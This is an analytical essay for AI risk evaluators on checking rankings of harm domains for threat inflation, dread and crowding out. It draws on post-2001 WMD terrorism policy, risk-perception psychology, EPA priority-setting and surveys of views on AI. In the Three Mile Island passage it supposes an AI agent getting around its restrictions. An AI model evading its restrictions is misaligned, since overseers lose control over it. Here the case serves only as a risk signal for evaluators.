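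Power centralization could rise from near the bottom of the ranking if evaluators apply the weight to every existential catastrophe instead of only to extinction. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance each year of a permanent dictatorship that kills nobody but destroys half the value of the future. A ranking by death toll gives it zero. At a weight of 5, losing the whole future counts as four times the deaths of everyone alive now, so losing half of it counts as 16 billion deaths. The domain then scores 16,000 a year, above the 12,000 from the rise in cybercrime.

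## Checking for threat inflation: terrorism with weapons of mass destruction after 2001

When a ranking gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, making one look slightly more plausible can move its domain up the list. Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger or likelier than the evidence supports, and it is hard to detect when the event has never happened. After September 11, 2001, the United States spent years preparing for terrorists with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons). Officials often ranked that threat by its worst case. Their critics later calculated how many attacks the response would have needed to stop to justify its cost.

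### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney about a meeting between al-Qaeda's leaders and Pakistani nuclear scientists, held in Afghanistan a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. The journalist Ron Suskind described the briefing in a 2006 book and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*. By his account, Cheney responded that if there was even a 1% chance of the scientists helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Suskind thinks this one percent doctrine guided the administration for years.

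The worry had some basis. According to *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, a Libyan informant told the CIA that the scientists' organisation had once asked whether Libya wanted help building nuclear weapons.

The doctrine amounts to applying the worst-case rule to any threat with at least a 1% chance of happening. Suppose one threat has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and another has a 50% chance of killing 10,000. The second has the higher expected toll, at 5,000 deaths compared with 1,000, but an official who treats both as certain will judge the first to be ten times worse.

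ABC News' *Who's Counting* points out that even a chance below 1% can justify some action. But treating a 1% chance as a certainty distorts the ranking of risks.

Nobody could apply the doctrine to every threat. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) notes that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and that the administration didn't treat every such threat as a certainty. It concludes that the doctrine was a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. If officials can choose which 1% threats to treat as certain, the ranking may just reflect what they already wanted to do.

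### The anthrax letters and the spending that followed

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The panic and the investigation also cost the government and the economy billions of dollars, as former senator Bob Graham noted in remarks reported in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Officials and scientists could now use a real attack to imagine much larger ones. The Institute of Medicine's *Biological Threats and Terrorism* (2002) warned that another attack could come at any time and be far larger.

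The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If so, the attack came from inside the programme meant to protect against one, and building more such laboratories could add to the risk. In January 2009, the Arms Control Association reported that between tens and hundreds of high-containment laboratories didn't have to register with the government.

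Federal spending on homeland security rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009, according to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011). Biodefence was only part of that total, which also covered measures such as airport screening. Funding for research on vaccines and other biological defences grew substantially, according to the Arms Control Association.

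### A forecast for the end of 2013

Congress set up the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, chaired by Graham. Its report *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, opens with the forecast that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively and urgently. The commission thought a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one. It ranked threats by worst case when it decided early on to cover only these two types, which could kill the most people, although its mandate also included chemical and radiological weapons.

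The commission interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, but the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* objects that the commission never explained, in over 100 pages, how those interviews led to its judgment of "more likely than not".

The forecast also didn't define the event clearly. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, told the Arms Control Association that it was based on a government estimate in which a single letter that killed one or several people would have counted. Most readers probably imagined something much worse.

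The condition made the forecast harder to test, because supporters could attribute any period without an attack to decisive action. Some news organisations dropped the condition. For example, the website of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism lists a CNN story headlined "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says".

By the end of 2013, no terrorist had killed large numbers of people with a biological or nuclear weapon. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) reports that in the twelve years after September 11, Islamist terrorists killed 19 people in the United States, 16 with guns and three with homemade bombs. In April 2013 a man mailed letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama and a senator, but nobody died. By the standard Sokolski described, one death from those letters could have made the forecast correct.

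### Giving probabilities to people who adapt

The Department of Homeland Security finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents using event trees, a method that nuclear engineers use for reactor accidents. An event tree splits an attack into steps, such as choosing a target, and experts give a probability for each step. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment in 2008 and recommended against basing decisions on it until the department fixed its faults.

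The council's main objection was that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who, unlike earthquakes, may look for the least protected city. The council therefore wanted the analysis to calculate the probability of each choice from the attackers' aims and the defences they can see, rather than use experts' guesses as inputs, as the department had done.

Suppose an attack on target A would kill 200 people on average and an attack on target B would kill 100. Experts give an 80% chance that terrorists will choose A, so the expected toll of an attack is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100, or 180 deaths. New defences at A cut its toll to 50. If the 80% stays fixed, the expected toll falls to 60. But terrorists who notice the defences will switch to B, and the toll will be 100. Keeping the probability fixed therefore overstates the number of deaths the defences prevent, giving 120 instead of 80.

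Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, argue that the method could also make a threat look too small. Before September 11, experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target, and another to it using planes as weapons. Multiplying those probabilities together and then by the death toll would have made the risk look insignificant. This is a fair warning about judging scenarios one at a time. Any exact plot is unlikely in advance, but an assessment that added up all the plausible plots could still have found a serious risk.

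The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a defence of its approach from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. In the department's *Attachments to the DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), they argue that experts can estimate attack probabilities under current defences and revise the estimates whenever those defences change. They also think relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. For example, experts may agree that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one without knowing how likely either is. Of the seven specialists they consulted, five agreed that event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two had reservations about using such methods alone, but wanted to supplement them rather than replace them.

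Revising the probabilities would correct the error in the example above, if someone did it each time. AI evaluators have the same problem, because an attacker who encounters strong safeguards against biological misuse may switch to another company's model or to a different kind of attack. Evaluators should expect a ranking to change after developers act on it.

### Break-even analysis

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart avoid estimating the probability of an attack. They calculate how often attacks would have to happen for the spending to pay for itself:

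$$n = \frac{C}{L \times r}$$

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the security measures, *L* is the loss from one successful attack, *r* is the share of the risk that the measures remove, and *n* is the number of attacks that would succeed each year without the measures.

In their 2011 paper, the cost is $75 billion a year. This is the increase since 2001 in federal, state, local and intelligence spending on domestic security, after inflation. They assume that older measures and a more alert public remove 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45%. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the result is

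$$n = \frac{\$75 \text{ billion}}{\$100 \text{ million} \times 0.45} \approx 1{,}667 \text{ attacks a year}$$

That is more than four a day. Larger attacks need to be less frequent:

| Loss from one attack | Example | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A car bomb in Times Square | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About 5 every 6 years |
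| $1 trillion | A nuclear bomb at a port | 1 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | 1 every 30 years |

Mueller and Stewart conclude that the spending was excessive. The first three rows strongly support them, because nothing suggests that attacks would have been nearly that frequent without the spending. The last row is less clear, since someone could believe that a nuclear attack would have happened every 30 years. They answer that anyone who believes this should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism in particular. Most of the money went on protection against much smaller attacks, even though officials justified it by citing the worst case.

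The method works better for individual measures than for a whole budget. The 2014 paper applies it to the FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year. If that work removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one attack like September 11 every 60 years, which is much easier to believe.

Their tables leave out biological attacks, and including one changes the results. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, the toll Righetti assumes in his bioterrorism model, would do $20 trillion of harm at $8 million per death. A hypothetical biodefence programme that cost $5 billion a year and removed a tenth of the risk would break even if such an epidemic would otherwise happen once every 400 years. Righetti estimates about one every 670 years without AI assistance, which is too rare to justify the programme, and one every 100 years with it, which is easily frequent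 enough.

Mueller and Stewart also use insurance prices as evidence that attacks are unlikely. In 2009 the median yearly premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a chance of less than 1 in 30,000 that terrorists would destroy it. But the federal government had promised to pay most of the losses from an extreme attack, so insurers didn't have to charge for the worst cases. The premium is therefore useful evidence about ordinary bombings but little evidence about a nuclear or biological attack.

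### What the quiet years show

A lack of attacks can mean that the threat was small or that prevention worked. People often favour the first explanation because a prevented disaster leaves little to see. This is known as the preparedness paradox.

The years without an attack are also weak evidence of how likely such a rare event is. Even if a nuclear attack could be expected once every 30 years and the new security did nothing to stop it, the chance of seeing none in twelve years would be about two-thirds. If the commission's forecast is taken as a 50% chance of an attack by the end of 2013, no attack was just as likely. Someone who at first thought 50% and 5% equally likely to be the true chance should still have given the commission's figure about a one-in-three chance of being right after five years without an attack.

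Some of the spending also helped with other emergencies. In 2006 Congress created the agency BARDA to develop medical defences against biological attacks and pandemics, and BARDA later helped pay for Covid-19 vaccines. A break-even calculation that counts only terrorism leaves out that benefit, although the benefit applies to little of the $75 billion.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate a small threat from successful prevention:

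- **Foiled plots:** If prevention stopped major attacks, investigators should have found some advanced plots. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States. Some plotters talked about toppling buildings, but this seems to have been far beyond their abilities.
- **Timing:** Few plots came to light in the months and years just after September 11, before much of the new security was in place. That is hard to explain if the new security was what held terrorists back.
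- **Other countries:** Britain, Canada and Australia appear to spend less than half as much as the United States in proportion to their size. If spending explained the quiet, they should have suffered more attacks, after allowing for how attractive each country is as a target.
- **Secret successes:** Officials sometimes claim to have stopped plots they can't disclose. A *Washington Post* reporter asked for examples, even in general terms, and received none.

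This evidence suggests that officials greatly exaggerated the threat from ordinary terrorism. It is less informative about a biological attack, because one capable group could do enormous damage.

The best evidence about terrorism with weapons of mass destruction is what happened when terrorists tried it. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg argued that officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism by reasoning from what was technically possible instead of from what terrorist groups had achieved. The Cato Institute recommends his work as a sober account of terrorists' "utterly failed" attempts to develop biological weapons. Those failures are good evidence that developing these weapons was too hard for the groups that tried, but weaker evidence about future groups if AI can supply the skills those groups lacked.

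### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Advocates of government action on AI, as well as sceptics, compare it with terrorism. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, compare AI risk today with terrorism risk in 2001 and want governments to copy part of the response. They acknowledge that many observers think society is overreacting to frontier AI. Those observers could treat the same history as a warning against overreaction.

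The comparison with AI risk holds in two ways. AI catastrophes have few or no precedents, so evaluators lack base rates, and the people who describe the worst cases often have a stake in being believed. A company that calls its next model dangerous is advertising how capable it is, and a research group that studies a risk needs funders who take that risk seriously. In counterterrorism, Michael Sheehan, a former New York police official quoted by Mueller and Stewart, observed that predicting the worst is always safer because exaggerators rarely have to answer for it. AI companies also have much more reason than security agencies did to play risks down, since finding a danger can delay a product.

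The biggest difference is that evaluators can measure what an AI model can do. Nobody could test an undiscovered terrorist cell, or repeat the years after 2001 without the extra security. Evaluators can give a model the same task with its safeguards on and off. If it succeeds only with them off, the safeguards are working. If it fails both times, it probably lacks the ability, although tests can miss abilities that a more determined user would find.

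Those tests still don't show who wants to cause harm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a senior intelligence official's 2006 testimony that focusing on technology alone can lead people to "speculate on nightmare scenarios that are not grounded in reality". He thought the key questions were what actual adversaries intended and could do. This criticism applies to an evaluator who forecasts mass deaths from a high test score without asking who would carry out the attack.

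AI also changes much faster than terrorist groups did. Mueller and Stewart found little evidence that terrorists were becoming more destructive, and reasonably asked anyone who expected a sudden jump to explain it. With AI, a new model can be the explanation, so several quiet years with weaker models are not a good reason to ignore the threats from a new one. In April 2026, the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called leading banks together to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's new model at the time.

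### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to estimate the cost of AI disasters the way it already does for terrorism. Under a law passed in 2002, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses from an extreme attack. The Treasury has also collected data from insurers every year since 2016. The Treasury describes one imaginary attack in detail, and each insurer estimates what it would have to pay. Nearly all insurers have had to take part since 2017, when more than 700 did.

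The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, which needs up to a week to restore service. Insurers consider property damage, lost business and disability claims, then calculate how much they and the government would each pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses totalled more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

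Carpenter and colleagues argue that a version for AI would produce professional loss estimates and help officials think of safeguards they could put in place now. They concede that a scenario about one group of data centres doesn't capture how an AI disaster could be global or set off other disasters.

They also think underwriting would discourage catastrophizing, because it gives less emphasis to the least plausible disasters. This is their weakest claim, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers estimate how much it would cost, not how likely it is. An evaluator who ranked domains by these estimates would therefore be using the worst-case rule.

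The choice of scenario can affect a loss estimate more than the insurers' skill does. In 2006, actuaries estimated that a truck bomb in Washington would cost $5.5 billion and that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack there would cost $196.8 billion, about 36 times as much (Insurance Journal, 2006).

Nobody has checked such estimates against a real catastrophe either. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018) call the insurance programme *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing* in their title. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026) says the programme wasn't designed for cyber risk, and that most cyber incidents American companies suffer probably don't count as terrorism. An AI version would need its own definition of covered losses.

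The Treasury could make the exercise more useful for ranking by also asking what yearly premium each insurer would charge to cover the whole loss without government support. If insurers would cover a $240 billion loss for $240 million a year, they must think the yearly chance of that loss is no more than about 1 in 1,000. A refusal to quote any price would show that insurers don't trust any estimate of the risk.

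### Signs of inflation to check for

Evaluators can look for several warning signs in the evidence behind a domain's rank:

- **The deadline keeps moving.** The political scientist Graham Allison, another of the commissioners, warned in 1995 of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out. In 2004 he thought a nuclear attack on America was more likely than not in the decade ahead, and he repeated this two years later without shortening the period. Evaluators should keep old forecasts and score them.
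- **The scoring adds likelihood to severity.** The Department of Homeland Security often gave potential targets up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100. Multiplying would have given it zero.
- **The results are only relative.** The department's bioterrorism assessment rescaled its results without giving the number it had divided by, so nobody could tell whether the top-ranked agent was likely to kill ten people or a million. Evaluators should ask for deaths or dollars.
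- **Adjectives replace evidence about the attacker.** A 2009 plan for protecting infrastructure spent two paragraphs on the "terrorist adversary", which it called relentless, patient and flexible. For AI, the equivalent is a scenario with a "sophisticated actor" and no account of who that is or what they have tried.
- **The worst case pays for something else.** If extinction justifies a testing budget, some of the tests should address a route to extinction.

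A domain can show all these signs of inflation and still be dangerous. The National Research Council rejected the department's assessment but still called bioterrorism arguably the most important homeland security challenge of the era. Evaluators who find them should re-estimate the risk without the doubtful figures, and lower the domain's rank only if the new estimate supports it.

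## Checking whether dread and novelty are driving the order

An evaluator can overrate a threat without meaning to. An engineered pandemic is more frightening than card fraud, and that fear may raise its score more than the evidence justifies. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied which hazards frighten people most and why.

### Rating hazards on scales

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to nuclear power. Participants also rated these hazards on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread.

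The researchers averaged the ratings, which gave each hazard nine numbers, then looked for scales that rose and fell together. For example, hazards that people considered new also tended to seem poorly understood to them. Factor analysis, a statistical method, replaces such overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. Here, two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards.

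Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a larger version with 81 hazards and 18 scales, and names the two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power was near the extreme on both. Dread risk mattered more than unknown risk to the public, who wanted the strictest regulation for the hazards they dreaded most.

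Slovic also compared how different groups ranked the original 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' judgements closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.62 for League members and 0.50 for students.

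League members guessed that nuclear power killed about 20 people in an average year, the lowest figure for any of the 30 hazards, but they expected about 100 times as many deaths in a disastrous year. They seem to have ranked it by its worst case. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since rare disasters can make up most of the expected harm.

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, that novelty carries little weight and that researchers haven't measured dread properly. Averaging people's ratings also hides their disagreements, which makes the pattern look tidier than it is. *Public health crisis as a stress test* used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, and found that nine standard measures didn't always sort into dread and unknown risk.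 An evaluator has good reason to check whether dread has distorted a ranking, but less reason to assume that novelty has.

### When people stop responding to probability

Strong feelings can also cause probability neglect, or disregard for the odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% took the money, but when each had a 1% chance, 65% preferred the kiss.

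Another experiment asked how much people would pay to avoid something bad. These were the median answers:

| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the price rose 18-fold for the money but only about 1.4-fold for the shock. Evaluators who reacted to pandemics the way these participants reacted to shocks would hardly change a score when the probability changed. They might believe they were ranking by expected harm when they were actually ranking by worst case.

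The shocks in that experiment were hypothetical. *A shocking experiment* (2007) had people choose between gambles with real shocks, and found that they weighted probabilities much as people do in gambles for money. People who face the outcome themselves may pay more attention to the odds. Evaluators who score imagined disasters are closer to the hypothetical case, so probability neglect is worth testing for but can't be assumed.

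### How publicity feeds on itself

Fear can spread through a society even if each person is trying to judge the evidence fairly. In a 1999 article, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein called one such process an availability cascade. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage supplies examples, the resulting concern leads to more coverage, and people who know little about the danger take other people's worry as evidence. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Campaigners who understand this can start a cascade deliberately.

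One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. It became national news in 1978, and two years later Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up such sites. They argue that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the coverage implied.

Experts can start a cascade too. In the 1970s, scientists who worked with recombinant DNA publicly raised the possible dangers of their own research. The most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The same may happen with AI. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements can amplify fear of existential threats without any actual disaster. A cascade explains why many people hold a belief, but the belief may still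 be true.

### The EPA ranks its own work

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency checked whether its effort was going to the largest risks. Its report *Unfinished Business* (1987) is a useful precedent because it ranked whole problem areas, as AI evaluators have to do.

Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, describes how about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 problem areas. Four groups each ranked the areas by a different type of risk: cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as damaged buildings and poor visibility. The agency didn't combine the four rankings, because nobody had decided how to weigh different harms against each other, for example a cancer case against a dead lake.

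The experts relied on judgement more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but there were hundreds or thousands of others, and they had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or just a small part of the problem. They deliberately left out how voluntary, familiar or fair each risk was, so their ranking excluded much of what the psychologists had found to matter to the public.

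EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) sets the results beside opinion polls from 1984 to 1986, which ranked 15 environmental problems:

| Problem | EPA experts | Place in public concern |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | Medium to low | 1 |
| Chemical plant accidents | Mixed, or medium to low | 3 |
| Pesticides on food | High to medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 |
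| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 |
| Global warming | Low for health, high for ecosystems and welfare | 15 |

The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its experts' estimates. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and little into indoor air pollution.

Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, explained part of the gap in EPA Journal. The risks from waste sites are involuntary, intrusive and easy to blame on someone, while indoor air pollution comes from familiar products with obvious benefits. In the polls, 76% of people called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their health. Allen also acknowledged that the public lacked information the experts had and was answering a somewhat different question.

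Global warming was unfamiliar and could affect the whole world, yet the public ranked it last, so novelty and catastrophic potential alone don't explain the ranking. Allen suggested that its consequences were too distant to imagine and its causes too diffuse to blame on anyone. An AI harm with those features could also rank too low.

The public was less clearly wrong about chemical plant accidents. Allen described them as a medium or low risk, but Morgenstern listed accidental toxic releases among the relatively high risks the agency was neglecting. Two insiders could read the same study differently because a problem's rank depended on the type of harm. The polls also covered the period just after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. That disaster may have made such accidents unusually easy to imagine, but it was also evidence of how bad they could be.

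The study ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so some problems scored low because the agency was already controlling them well. It also didn't consider how cheaply the agency could reduce each risk. For both reasons, the study wasn't a full guide to where money should go. Morgenstern still suspected that extra money would do more good in the neglected, high-risk areas, because the first measures in a new area are usually the most cost-effective.

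The agency's next administrator, William Reilly, asked its outside science advisers to review the study. Their report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended directing effort to the best opportunities for reducing risk. Leslie Roberts, writing in *Science* that year, quoted Reilly's deputy as expecting "a rapid evolutionary change, not a revolutionary one".

Even that was optimistic, because GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency's funding still followed public opinion more closely than scientific estimates of risk. About a dozen laws determined what the agency worked on, and it had little freedom to move money between them. AI evaluators usually have more freedom, so a better ranking could change what they test much sooner.

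### What frightens people about AI

Recent surveys offer limited evidence about dread and AI because most ask only which harms worry people or how risky those harms seem. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but it assumes this from earlier theory and does not measure it. A direct test would ask people to rate fraud, engineered pandemics, loss of control and other AI harms on the scales psychologists use for dread and novelty.

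*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024 with a 2023 survey of the British public. When asked how AI could harm people's lives, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, which is not a dread risk.

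The researchers also named what worried them most about AI. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The response rate was under 8%. The survey also predates much more capable models, so the percentages may have changed.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured what moves people to act, which isn't the same as what they consider most dangerous. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the American public and AI experts both worry a lot about inaccurate information, but the public worries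 more than experts do about job losses.

Extinction isn't near the top of these lists, though it should be if dread alone determined the order. People may find it too remote or unlikely, as they found global warming in the 1980s. They may also avoid choosing it when a survey asks about their own lives.

Brauner and colleagues did find signs of alarm when they asked about scenarios one at a time. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, with each person rating a random 15. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports that the public was deeply concerned about a total loss of human control, while the experts thought it highly unlikely. Overall, the experts saw less risk than the public. When judging a scenario, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts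 gave it only a third as much weight as benefit.

AI experts therefore share some of the public's main worries but are generally less alarmed. Their rankings may still reflect dread. The risk experts in Slovic's comparison could use known death tolls, but AI experts have no such record for catastrophes and must rely more on imagination. However, the panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked overreliance, a familiar problem, higher by concern than by severity, the opposite of what dread would predict.

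Attention to visible harms can also distort rankings. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 Americans, concludes that people can be good at using AI while unaware of harms in how companies develop it. An evaluator who corrected only for dread would miss harms that rank too low because few people notice them.

### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic thinks experts who dismiss public fears as ignorance miss real concerns about consent, control and fairness, which a death count leaves out. Dying in a climbing accident differs from dying from water that a factory secretly poisoned, even if the probability is the same, because the climber chose the risk and could have stopped. People also care whether those who bear a risk get any of the benefits.

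He also argues that an accident can be a signal of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people already understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can suggest that its operators don't understand the technology. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. Similarly, an AI agent that gets around its restrictions without doing damage could reasonably raise an evaluator's estimate of future harm.

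*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* offers an evolutionary explanation for why people react so strongly to dangers that could harm many of them at once. The explanation is somewhat plausible. If each of 100 villagers has an independent 1% chance of dying this year, the village expects one death and will almost certainly survive. A 1% chance that everyone dies also means one expected death, but it is a far greater threat to the village's survival.

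In a 2002 review of Slovic's collected papers, Sunstein accepts that fairness and consent can matter, but thinks many public judgements are factual mistakes caused by vivid examples and neglect of probability. Protection then goes to the wrong people. After September 11, for instance, many Americans drove instead of flying because they misjudged which was safer, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result.

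Both are right about different parts of dread. A ranking should take consent and fairness into account, because people who know all the facts can still hold those values. It should also count an accident as a signal if the accident changes the estimated probability of something worse. But fear by itself isn't evidence that a disaster is likely. A harm distribution already includes the possible deaths of millions, so adding points for how catastrophic a domain feels counts those deaths twice. If evaluators want large disasters to count for more than their expected deaths, they should state the extra weight openly.

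### Scoring domains without their names

An evaluator can test for dread by hiding the domains' names. Someone who won't be scoring writes a card for each domain that lists the possible amounts of harm and their probabilities, who would suffer, whether they accepted the risk, how reversible the damage is, and how uncertain the figures are. All the cards use the same neutral wording and avoid words such as "bioweapon" and "rogue". The evaluator then randomly splits the experts into two groups. One scores the cards without the names, and the other scores the same cards with the names added.

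Invented average scores out of 100 show what the result might look like:

| Domain | Card only | Card with name | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 62 | 48 | −14 |
| Cyberattacks on hospitals | 56 | 58 | +2 |
| Biological misuse | 50 | 74 | +24 |

Adding the names reverses the order. If two groups that score the same unnamed cards usually differ by about 4 points, chance is unlikely to explain the changes in the scores for fraud and biological misuse.

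A name can bring relevant knowledge to mind as well as dread, so the gap alone doesn't prove that dread is responsible. The evaluator should ask the second group for its reasons. If someone points out that a pathogen could spread across borders before anyone detected it, the evaluator should add that fact to the card and have a new group score it. If the reason is that victims never agreed to the risk, the evaluator should give consent a stated weight in every domain. If nobody can give a reason, the score without the name is the better guide.

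Varying the stated probability directly tests for probability neglect. Some scorers get a card with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, and others get the same card with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If they estimate expected harm in deaths, and the disaster accounts for all the harm, the second group's estimate should be a tenth of the first's. A much smaller difference would mean the scorers are responding mainly to the size of the disaster.

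*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) used a related design. Participants rated their concern about 12 named AI risks, then judged ten applications, such as hiring platforms and public surveillance, that were described without naming the risks. The category "general AI risks" had no matching application. The applications also included details that the names didn't, so those details could explain a difference between the two ratings. Evaluators can avoid this by keeping everything on the card identical except the name.

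Specialists will sometimes recognise a domain anyway, since few hazards spread from person to person and kill millions. The evaluator can ask them to guess each name afterwards and see whether those who guessed correctly gave different scores. Dread may also have already inflated the probabilities on the cards, which hiding the names can't correct. The people who estimate the probabilities should therefore work separately from those who set priorities, and should record the evidence for each figure so that others can check it.

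## Checking which likelier harms lose attention

Even a ranking that isn't influenced by dread can hurt the domains near the bottom. Crowding out happens when one domain loses attention, money or testing effort because another ranks higher. Since at least 2023, critics have accused people who worry about AI catastrophes of causing it. The criticism applies most strongly to ranking by worst case, which can put harms that have never happened above harms that happen every day.

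To show crowding out, a critic needs evidence that a domain lost something and that the higher-ranked domain caused the loss. Evidence of the loss is much easier to find than evidence of its cause.

### The charge in its authors' words

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. The paper's authors objected in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

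They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to identify AI-made media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

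The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in an editorial that June. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, quotes its view that fearmongering about existential risk is not constructive, while serious discussion of actual risks is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's account of how the distraction might work. Talk of doomsday, on this account, encourages countries to race for powerful AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

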